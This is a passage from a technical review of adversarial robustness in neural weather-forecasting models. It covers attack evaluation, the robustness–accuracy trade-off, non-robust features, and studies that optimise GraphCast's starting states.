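The unlimited-budget check fails outright for forecasting models. With no limit, an attacker can turn any photograph into a picture of something else, so a success rate below 100% on an image classifier suggests that the attack is broken. Success against a forecasting model depends on a threshold, and no budget can reach a threshold outside the range of weather the model can produce. Under a moving reference, a perfectly faithful model should show no error at any budget that leaves the input physically valid. A success rate of zero would then be correct, and the tester would need other evidence that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the attack on a model deliberately made vulnerable, which for a forecast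 could be a copy of the network with a known error in its response to one variable.

Another check is to double the number of steps and see whether the damage increases. If it does, the search hadn't finished. Even if it doesn't, the search may have stopped at one of the many local peaks of a chaotic loss. Running the search from several random starts is a better test, because widely different final values show that it is getting stuck.

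Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, and say that a worthless defence could pass every item. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to checklists more generally, because a list of symptoms gives no insight into the shape of the loss and treats masking as either present or absent, when it is a matter of degree. The paper argues for a numerical measure of masking for comparing networks.

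Forecasting has a natural candidate. For a given perturbation, the tester can compare the actual change in the forecast with the change that the Jacobian predicts:

$$r = \frac{\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)-J\delta\|}{\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|},$$

where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the whole forecast at $x$. Meteorologists have long used comparisons like this to check how far they can trust linearised versions of their solvers. If $r$ is close to 0, the gradient is a good guide for perturbations of that size. In the example with one doubling a day, a perturbation of 1% should grow to about 8% of natural variability after three days, and $r$ will probably be small. After ten days the Jacobian predicts 1,024% while the real change is around 100%, so $r$ is at least 9. Computing $J\delta$ takes about as much work as a few extra forecasts, and plotting $r$ against lead time would show at what range a failed attack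 stops being evidence of robustness.

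## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Adversarial training defends a network by training it on the damaging inputs that an attack finds. At every step, it attacks the current version of the network and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the attacked inputs. This has been the most successful defence for image classifiers, but classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Whether a forecast model would also become less accurate on ordinary inputs depends mostly on which output the training treats as correct for an attacked input.

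### How the trade-off appeared in vision

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 well-known classifiers of ImageNet photographs and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training on full datasets lowered ordinary accuracy, and that stronger attacks during training lowered it further. When there were few training examples, adversarial training instead raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, probably because the attacked images served as extra data.

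They also built a simple model in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

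An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

A better classifier can't avoid this trade-off. Take an attacked example with label $+1$ whose strong feature is also $+1$. Its weak features now follow the distribution for $-1$, so it looks exactly like an ordinary example of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier must label those ordinary examples $-1$, so it labels the attacked one $-1$ too. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the ordinary error rate is at most $q$, accuracy under attack is at most $19q$, where 19 is 0.95/0.05, the odds that the strong feature is correct. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. Using only the strong feature gives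 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More data wouldn't change this, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distributions.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) made the trade-off adjustable. It splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push into another class. The paper's training method, TRADES, has one term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), slightly simplified, it minimises

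$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping them constant. Increasing $\beta$ may improve robustness very little. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a network with several values of $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under attack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and peaked at a $\beta$ of 3.

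### The gap between image classes

The simple model of Tsipras and colleagues has a trade-off because its two classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real photographs also overlap. For each test image in four datasets, they measured the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset, measured as the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

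| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance to another class | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 7.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 45 |

If every ratio is above 2, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. An attacked image is at most $\epsilon$ from its own class. When the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the attacked image is more than $\epsilon$ from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. Distances between classes within the training sets also exceeded $2\epsilon$, apart from a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

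The nearest-class rule requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier. Yang and colleagues found that the three most robust training methods they tried, including TRADES, did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap when they combined it with two of the methods. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

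Five years of progress have reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images but not eliminated it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.3% of attacked images and 93.6% of ordinary ones correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on ordinary images. For the 96 models at that attack budget that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier. Wu and colleagues' best network is almost as robust, at 75.0%, and classifies 95.8% of ordinary images correctly. They used a larger network and trained it five times as long, which improved both accuracies.

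In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how accurate classifiers can become under attack by training networks of many sizes on synthetic images and extrapolating the results. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in a small test. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted.

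The argument from distances holds only if an altered image keeps its label until it comes close to an image of another class in the dataset. Yang and colleagues measured how far images in the dataset are from each other, but an altered picture of a horse can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any picture of a dog in the dataset. The original label is then the wrong reference for that image, as the original outcome is for a forecast whose correct outcome has changed.

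### Two true states behind one false input

For forecasts made from falsified data, the original outcome is the right reference, but there is no gap between classes. Suppose two possible states of the atmosphere, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both lie within the budget $\epsilon$ of an input $z$, so an attacker could turn either into $z$. Their outcomes, $G(x_1)$ and $G(x_2)$, are a distance $D$ apart, but a forecaster who receives $z$ has to give the same forecast in both cases. As with the wind falsified from 2 to 2.5 m/s, the two errors add up to at least $D$, so at least one of them is $D/2$ or more. This holds for any forecaster that has only $z$, whether it is a neural network, a physics-based solver or a human.

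Yang and colleagues' result corresponds to $D=0$, because an attack can never turn two pictures with different labels into the same picture. The outcome of a forecast, however, varies continuously with the starting state, so neighbouring states nearly always lead to different outcomes. In the earlier example, the physics multiplies a wind by 4 over four days and the attack budget is 0.5 m/s. An analysis of 2 m/s could come from a true value of 1.5 or 2.5 m/s, which lead to 6 and 10 m/s. Any forecast made from that analysis is wrong by at least 2 m/s in one of the two cases. If differences continue to double every two days, this minimum error rises to 4 m/s after six days and 8 m/s after eight. An attacker can raise it further by choosing a direction in which differences grow faster.

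Allowing some tolerance restores the gap between states that need different forecasts, but only for short forecasts. If any wind forecast within 2 m/s counts as correct, a forecast of 8 m/s is correct in both four-day cases. Two states then need different forecasts only if their outcomes differ by more than 4 m/s. For a four-day forecast, such states start more than 1 m/s apart, just too far for an attacker to make them produce the same input. For an eight-day forecast, they can start little more than 0.25 m/s apart, so the argument from distances fails. A yes-or-no gale warning doesn't restore the gap either, because the wind peaks just above the threshold on some days and just below it on others.

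The $D/2$ bound implies that some damage is unavoidable, but not that robustness reduces accuracy. If the outcome is exactly four times the state, the forecast $4z$ has no error on true inputs, and its worst error under attack is $4\times0.5=2$ m/s, the smallest the bound allows. The most accurate forecast is therefore also the most robust by this measure. A trade-off can appear when a forecaster minimises the *average* damage and exploits the rarity of extreme states.

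### A forecast with one coefficient

Let the state $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be

$$y = 4x + n,$$

where the noise $n$ also has variance 1 and stands for whatever the starting state doesn't determine. Both are Gaussian. The forecaster predicts $wx$ and chooses the coefficient $w$. Without an attack, the forecast error is $(4-w)x+n$, with variance

$$s^2 = (4-w)^2 + 1 .$$

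The attacker may now change $x$ by up to 0.5. If the outcome stays fixed, this shifts the forecast error by up to $a=0.5w$, and the worst direction is the one that adds to the existing error. The average worst-case squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|e|+a)^2\big] = s^2 + 2as\sqrt{2/\pi} + a^2,$$

where $e$ is the error before the attack and $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, is the average size of a standard Gaussian number. With a moving reference the outcome shifts by $4\delta$ while the forecast shifts by $w\delta$, so the same formula holds with $a=0.5\,|4-w|$.

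| Coefficient $w$ | Ordinary squared error | Worst case, fixed reference | Worst case, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.19 | 1.00 |
| 3.4 | 1.36 | 7.41 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 7.64 | 3.38 |
| 0 | 17.00 | 17.00 | 34.16 |

With a fixed reference, the best coefficient $w$ is about 3.4, which raises the ordinary error by 36% and lowers the worst-case error by 9%. A small reduction in $w$ from 4 always lowers the worst-case error here, because the attacker's shift falls in proportion to the reduction, while the ordinary error grows only with the square of the reduction.

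With a moving reference, the coefficient that is best for ordinary forecasts is also best under attack, so there is no trade-off. Training against a fixed reference would appear to make the model more robust, but would raise its worst error against the moving reference from 1.00 to 2.01.

The calculation gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because choosing the worst direction requires knowing the noise in advance. Attacks in research usually have this advantage because they run on past data with known outcomes. An attacker who knows the state but not the noise raises the squared error to 5.00 when $w$ is 4 and to 5.88 when $w$ is 3.4. Against this attacker, shrinking the coefficient increases the error unless the budget exceeds about 0.8.

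TRADES would introduce a similar bias into forecasting, because its second term penalises any change in the output, including a correct one. If squared differences replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the term becomes $0.25\beta w^2$, and the best coefficient is $4/(1+0.25\beta)$. Even a $\beta$ of 1 reduces the coefficient from 4 to 3.2.

### Many inputs

Real forecasts depend on many inputs, which makes the trade-off much harsher. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) is devoted to linear models of this kind. So is Ribeiro and colleagues' *Regularization Properties of Adversarially-Trained Linear Regression* (2023), which Sun lists among the works that keep the outcome fixed. For a linear forecast $w\cdot x$, the attacker's best perturbation has an exact formula, and the worst-case squared error is

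$$\big(|e| + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of $w$ if the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients if the budget limits each input separately. Adversarial training with a fixed outcome therefore penalises large coefficients, much as statisticians do to prevent overfitting. This is one way it can improve accuracy when data are scarce, an improvement Tsipras and colleagues saw on images.

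Suppose we replace the single input with 100 independent inputs, each with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 0.4. The variance of the outcome stays the same. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.5 can now move the accurate forecast by $100\times0.4\times0.5=20$, compared with 2 for a single input. This raises the accurate forecast's worst-case squared error to about 433. Ignoring every input and always predicting the average gives an error of 17, and no other choice of coefficients does better against this attack. The attacker's knowledge of the noise hardly matters here, because without it the accurate forecast still has an error of 401.

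As in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the useful information is spread over many weak inputs, and the attacker can change them all at once. Conditions are similar when an attacker can change every value of a global weather grid up to a set limit, although correlated errors and data assimilation restrict a real attacker far more than this calculation does.

If the true outcome changes with the perturbed input, the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|w-w_0\|_*$, where $w_0$ contains the true coefficients. This penalty is zero when the model's coefficients are correct, however large they are, so adversarial training pulls them towards their true physical values instead of towards zero.

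### Shrinkage without an attacker

Ordinary training with squared error can also shrink a model's response, because the analysis contains errors of its own. Suppose the forecaster sees $x$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An unusually high analysis is then partly a high state and partly a high error, so multiplying it by 4 overshoots on average. The best coefficient is

$$\frac{4}{1+0.5^2} = 3.2,$$

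which gives a mean squared error of 4.2, compared with 5.0 for a coefficient of 4. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 3.6, while the outcomes have one of 4.1. This is the one-variable version of the overly smooth maps that learned weather models produce, in which the predicted extremes are too weak.

Training with random errors and training against an attacker both make a forecasting model hedge between states it can't distinguish. The first averages over the likely states, while the second guards against the most damaging ones. A model trained on squared error may therefore gain some resistance to tampering by accident, while responding less strongly than the physical system to changes in the initial state. At long range, the forecast with the smallest squared error is the long-term average, which a falsified analysis can't change.

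Adversarial training with a fixed reference would make forecasts even smoother. ECMWF and NOAA have changed their training losses partly to get sharper forecasts, so a weather service that adopted this method could undo some of that work.

The result also depends on what counts as accuracy. In *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) added noise to the starting states of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, and solved it numerically. The error at each point and time grew quickly with the noise, but long-run statistics changed only gradually. A network trained on squared error alone reproduced those statistics poorly, and its simulated patterns sometimes collapsed into stripes. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalizes errors in those statistics.

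For a user who needs only long-run statistics, such as how often a region has heavy rain, $D$ is close to zero because nearby starting states lead to nearly the same answer. The bound then allows a model to be both accurate and robust, but it still forces a severe trade-off for a user who needs to know whether it will rain next Thursday.

### Training with outputs from a solver

In the linear example, the moving reference removes the trade-off because a linear model can match linear physics everywhere. Real networks only approximate the physics, so experiments are needed to test whether they can perform better under attack without losing accuracy. Sun took networks already trained on the Burgers and Darcy problems and trained them further on only perturbed inputs. Some perturbations were random, and others came from attacks on the current network. For random perturbations, Sun either kept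 the solver's output for the original input as the target or ran the solver again on the perturbed input.

The table shows how much the error, measured as half the squared error, then rose under an attack with a moving reference. Lower numbers mean the network follows the solver more closely under attack. The Burgers and Darcy columns have different scales.

| Further training | Burgers | Darcy, in millionths |
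|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092 | 9.7 |
| Random changes, original outputs | 0.0428 | 3.7 |
| Random changes, recomputed outputs | 0.0080 | 4.8 |
| Moving-reference attacks, recomputed outputs | 0.0031 | 1.7 |

On Burgers, training on randomly changed inputs with the original outputs made the network more than four times as vulnerable. This training teaches the network that changing the initial velocity should not affect the later flow, which is false. However, Sun describes the training run as failed, and the network's relative error was about 13% on new unperturbed inputs, compared with 2% on its training data. Some of its vulnerability may therefore have arisen because the network had stopped working properly. Recomputing the outputs for the random changes avoided the failure but improved only slightly on the original network. Training on attacked inputs with recomputed outputs cut the damage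 from attacks by two thirds.

On Darcy, keeping the original outputs helped. The random changes switched 0.5% to 5% of the points in the permeability map, and the steady pressure depends on the whole map, so the old solution may often have remained nearly right. That wouldn't explain why training on the original outputs worked slightly better than training on the recomputed ones. Sun didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

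The Darcy results are another reason to distrust the largest singular value as a measure of robustness. Training on moving-reference attacks reduced the damage from attacks by more than 80%, but almost doubled the largest singular value of the error's Jacobian.

Sun then measured accuracy without attacks, both on new inputs similar to the training data and on 50 shifted datasets. The shifted Burgers inputs included rougher velocities, sine waves and a square wave, while the shifted Darcy maps included tiles, rectangles and blobs. The table gives the average relative errors.

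| Further training | Burgers, familiar | Burgers, shifted | Darcy, familiar | Darcy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Random changes, original outputs | 12.9% | 16.2% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Random changes, recomputed outputs | 0.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Moving-reference attacks, recomputed outputs | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.2% |

The further training was equally long for all methods on a given problem, except for the failed Burgers run, whose errors were measured after 1,000 passes through the training data.

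On the Burgers equation, training on moving-reference attacks made the network more accurate than the original on both familiar and shifted inputs. Training on randomly changed inputs with recomputed outputs did even better on familiar inputs, because it needs no search and allowed nearly eight times as many passes in the same time. On the Darcy problem, the error on shifted inputs fell by more than 40%, but the error on familiar inputs rose by about three quarters.

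This loss of accuracy differs from the one in the linear example with a fixed reference. Here the solver gives each input its own correct output, whether the input is familiar or shifted, so nothing in the physics forces a trade-off between the two. Sun suggests that a network of limited size has to give up accuracy on one to gain it on the other, but didn't vary the size to check. A simpler explanation is that the network was trained only on attacked maps during this stage. Mixing ordinary maps back in might recover some of the lost accuracy.

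The strength of the attack also affects the trade-off. In a separate Darcy comparison with equal numbers of updates, Sun weakened the attack by leaving out the solver's derivative, but still recomputed the outputs. With the weaker attack, the error was 2.3% on familiar inputs and 7.9% on shifted ones, compared with 3.7% and 5.5% with the full attack. Someone who expects mostly familiar inputs might reasonably prefer the weaker attack.

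Even the networks' ranking under attack depends on the inputs. When Sun tested the Burgers networks against several kinds of attack, the network trained on randomly changed inputs with recomputed outputs had the lowest worst-case error on familiar inputs, but the one trained on moving-reference attacks had the lowest on shifted inputs.

The evidence on larger problems is limited. For the Navier–Stokes equations, Sun could run only six rounds of training on moving-reference attacks and did not compare the results with another training method. Accuracy improved on 1,015 of 1,442 datasets, but on only two of the 80 datasets in one group with an unusual range of input values.

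## Predictive but fragile input patterns

In the simple model of Tsipras and colleagues, thousands of weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, and an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs also contain such features, which they call non-robust, and that adversarial examples exist because classifiers use them. On this account, an attacked picture of a dog that a classifier labels "cat" contains a pattern that real pictures of cats also contain, although people can't see it.

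A forecast model may also respond to patterns too faint for a forecaster to notice. But some faint patterns in today's atmosphere determine the later weather, so a strong response to them may be correct.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues took a set of labelled photographs, picked a class at random for each one, and perturbed the photograph until a trained classifier assigned it to that class. They then replaced the correct label with the new class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and most of the labels would look wrong to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it classified 63% of them correctly, whereas guessing would get 10%.

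The visible dog can't have helped the new network, because the label was chosen at random. The network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also helped it recognize real cats. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" takes this as evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that occur naturally in the data.

The attack might also have made the dog look very slightly more like a cat to a person. A second version of the experiment guards against this by giving every dog the same wrong label, every cat another, and so on. A network that learned to recognise the visible animals would then misclassify nearly every ordinary test picture, but the network trained on these pictures still got 44% right.

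Their definition, slightly simplified, treats a feature as any function $g(x)$ that turns an image into a number. With a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0,$$

and it is robust if it stays useful when an attacker does the worst allowed thing to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Both conditions use the same label $y$, so the definition relies on a fixed reference.

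### Are the patterns really in the data?

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses later in 2019. In one, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them, with the wrong labels, learned nothing useful about real pictures. So some perturbations contain no predictive pattern and only exploit a flaw in one network. This is compatible with the original experiment, which shows only that many perturbations contain predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the perturbations without predictive patterns "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one particular set of weights.

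In a response in *Distill*, Eric Wallace trained a network on pictures that another network had misclassified without any attack, keeping the wrong labels. This network also did much better than chance on correctly labelled pictures. A trained network's wrong labels carry information about how it classifies, so a second network trained on them can partly copy the first. The new network in the original experiment may therefore have succeeded partly by copying.

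Others accept that the features exist but disagree about what they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features in networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The non-robust features were much less useful there than ordinary or robust ones, which suggests that they are shortcuts specific to learning from labels.

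In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to how a network represents concepts internally. They start from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated concepts. An attacker who shifts each of the 50 by 0.2 also shifts "cat" by $50\times0.1\times0.2=1$, without adding anything cat-like to the picture. In small networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of overlap changed the robustness, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap.

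This dispute is unsettled for images. In forecasting, a pattern in the data can help predict the later weather without affecting it, which raises a further question that doesn't arise with photographs.

### A fragile pattern can be real physics

In physical forecasting, the counterpart of a misleading feature is an input direction that affects the model's output but not the physical outcome. It is a small change $d$ for which $J_F d$ is large and $J_G d$ is close to zero, where $J_F$ and $J_G$ are the Jacobians of the network and the solver. A direction can meet this definition without being useful for prediction.

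The definition for images would give the wrong answer here. Suppose a faint temperature pattern in the starting state has an amplitude $u$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 K, and the atmosphere amplifies it 30 times over the following days. The later temperature anomaly is then $y=30u$, with a standard deviation of 3 K. The pattern is useful, since the average of $yu$ is 0.3. An attacker who may change $u$ by 0.2 K, while $y$ stays fixed, can lower that average to

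$$0.3 - 0.2\times\mathbb{E}|y| = 0.3 - 0.2\times 2.4 \approx -0.18 .$$

The pattern now predicts the wrong sign, so it counts as non-robust, even though it is entirely physical and a good model has to use it. With a moving reference, the outcome becomes $30(u+\delta)$ and the product becomes $30(u+\delta)^2$, which is never negative. ECMWF's singular vectors are patterns of this type.

A model can also forecast very well while responding wrongly to changes in its input. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is four times today's value $T$, and the data contain a second number $H$ that always equals $T$. (The thickness of a layer of air tracks its mean temperature almost this closely.) Networks that compute $2T+2H$ and $40T-36H$ are both exactly right every day. If someone raises $T$ by 0.5 and leaves $H$ alone, the first forecast rises by 1 and the second by 20.

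Small independent errors in the data would favour the first network, because errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each input would add about 0.03 to its typical error and 0.54 to the second network's. Training therefore discourages the most extreme responses, but only in input directions where the data vary. In other directions, the response depends on the network's design and on chance.

### Starting states that improve GraphCast's forecasts

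Vonich and Hakim provide the most evidence on this question, although they set out to study how far ahead weather is predictable. In the 732 cases from 2020, their search for better starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day error against ERA5 by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%. In the subset optimised over 32 days, the 15-day forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary five-day ones. Useful skill lasted 27.5 days, roughly twice the theoretical limit.

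The changes to the starting states were small. At 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the temperature changes had a typical standard deviation of 0.33 K. The height of the 500 hPa surface changed by about 5 m and the wind at 200 hPa by about 0.4 m/s. The paper describes these sizes as similar to typical analysis errors, so size alone doesn't rule out the altered states.

The improved forecasts have two possible explanations. ERA5 contains errors, and the search may have removed them, giving GraphCast a more accurate starting state. Or the search may have found patterns that push GraphCast towards the right answer but weren't present in the real atmosphere. Because the search had access to the right answer throughout, a good final score isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

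Part of the change certainly comes from the network. GraphCast passes information between places through a mesh made by repeatedly subdividing an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. On a map of how much the temperature changes vary from case to case, the corners and edges of this mesh appear as a faint web of lower values. There is no reason for errors in ERA5 to follow this mesh. However, the web doesn't show what share of the improvement is specific to GraphCast.

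### Is this an adversarial attack?

Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt this objection. One is that an attacker tries to increase the error, while they reduce it. But a targeted attack also minimises a distance, the one between the model's output and the attacker's chosen target, and their search has the same form with the real weather as the target. If GraphCast responds to a pattern that has no effect on the real atmosphere, a search can use that pattern to move the forecast towards the truth as easily as away from it.

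They also report that the error repeatedly levels off at a clear lower limit, and that ten times as many search steps hardly reduce it. This is good evidence that the search has converged. But the damage from an attack also levels off when it reaches the most that the network and the budget allow, so a limit alone doesn't show that the changes are physical.

Their best argument is the length of the forecast. The altered starting state has to produce 56 correct weather maps in a row, one every six hours for 14 days, which seems to require great precision. The search adjusts 10.8 million numbers to match about 300 million, so it can't fit everything. In one test, they began from a randomly chosen state instead of the analysis for that date, and the search still ended close to the usual result. A search that exploited arbitrary quirks would probably have ended somewhere else. Still, the starting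 state that best compensates for GraphCast's own errors might be just as unique as the true one.

The average change over all 732 cases looks physically realistic. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding this average change alone to every starting state lowers the error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the 86% reduction therefore comes from changes specific to each date, and the agreement with the balloon measurements doesn't show whether those changes are real.

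Finally, they cite Ilyas and colleagues for the view that the patterns behind adversarial examples are predictive features, not bugs. This doesn't help their case much, because a pattern that helps a network predict ERA5 may have no effect on the atmosphere, as the example of $T$ and $H$ shows.

### The same improvement from changing the network

A follow-up greatly weakens the argument from forecast length. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. The table shows how much the error fell over the ten days of the forecast.

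| What the search could change | Mean reduction in error |
|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
| The network's weights, with one correction for the whole forecast | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The network's weights, with a new correction each day | 87% |

Adjusting just 1,536 of GraphCast's trainable parameters, about 0.004% of the total, cut the error at day ten by 71%, although it made the forecast slightly worse at six hours. Such a small adjustment is very unlikely to have repaired the model's physics in general. A likelier explanation is that small changes early in a chaotic forecast, whether to the starting state or to the weights, grow large enough to alter its course. A long run of accurate maps therefore doesn't require a more accurate starting state.

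The researchers originally took the 30-day forecasts as a sign that the atmosphere itself is predictable for that long. They now say the results with daily corrections make them less certain of this. They can't clearly separate meaningful corrections from overfitting to one stretch of weather.

Even when a model consists of physical equations, an improved forecast is poor evidence of a correct starting state. In the 1990s meteorologists used adjoints, programs that compute derivatives backwards through a solver, to find the changes to an analysis (the estimated starting state) that would most have improved a two-day forecast. They called these changes "key analysis errors". Isaksen and colleagues showed in 2005 that the name was too optimistic, as Vonich and Hakim recount. Different ways of measuring the forecast error produced very different changes with similar benefits, and the changes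 often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

### What transfer between models can show

If a change to the starting state corrects a real error, it should help other models too. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei with a different architecture and a 24-hour step, from all 732 altered states. At four days, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The two models had improved by similar amounts at ten days in an earlier study of a single 2021 heatwave, but that case wasn't typical.

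A preprint version of the work suggested a rough ratio of two parts model error to one part error in the starting state, which would mean that about a third of the improvement comes from real corrections to the starting state. That share may be too low, because Pangu-Weather can't use everything in the altered states and some real corrections may have been lost. It takes one input time where GraphCast takes two, has no input for vertical motion, and works on a finer grid, so the states have to be interpolated.

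The other problem would make it too high, because both networks learned from ERA5, which also supplied the correct answers for the test. Any systematic error in ERA5, such as a circulation that is too weak, affects both the networks and the scoring. A change that exploits what the networks share will transfer between them even if it is physically wrong.

Research on images gives a strong reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer between models. Those made for one classifier often fool another with a different design, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to both classifiers learning the same non-robust features from the same kind of data. On their account, transfer is a normal property of adversarial examples, so it can't prove that an input isn't one.

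A failure to transfer is more informative. If a change helps GraphCast greatly and Pangu-Weather hardly at all, and the lost inputs don't explain the difference, then most of the change is specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim's follow-up paper supports this reading. As the search relied more on the starting state and less on the weights, GraphCast's gain from the new starting state alone rose from 29% to 75%, while Pangu-Weather's gain from the same states rose only from 8% to 13%.

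They then allowed the search to change the starting state only if the change improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Improvements that helped only GraphCast had to come from changes to its weights. Without this rule, the new starting states had reduced GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%. When GraphCast also used the adjusted weights, its error still fell by 75%.

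The gap is smaller partly because the referee accepted changes based on the same ten-day error that the comparison reports. Some of the benefit to Pangu-Weather also came from stopping the search sooner. On half of the dates, an unrefereed search that stopped at the best point for Pangu-Weather did better than the refereed one. The referee also learned from ERA5, so it can still miss errors common to both models, as the researchers acknowledge.

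In twelve cases, Vonich and Hakim took both the starting states and the correct answers from NASA's MERRA-2, and the error again fell greatly. The method therefore doesn't depend on ERA5 as its target, but the result also shows that the search can fit GraphCast to whichever reanalysis is used, so switching reanalyses doesn't solve the problem by itself. A more demanding test would be to start a physics-based model from the altered states and compare its forecasts with raw observations. A failure in that test wouldn't be conclusive, because the physics-based model has its own errors.

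### Testing responses against known dynamics

One can test a model by making a change whose effect is already known and checking whether the model reproduces that effect, rather than whether the forecast improves. Hakim and Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024). They added a local disturbance to average weather conditions, which did not match any real day in the model's training data.

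In the forecasting model, a steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts, with waves spreading towards the poles. A disturbance on the jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. When only the height of the 500 hPa surface was changed, the wind adjusted to it within about six hours, as it should. A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic became a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not if all the moisture was removed from the air.

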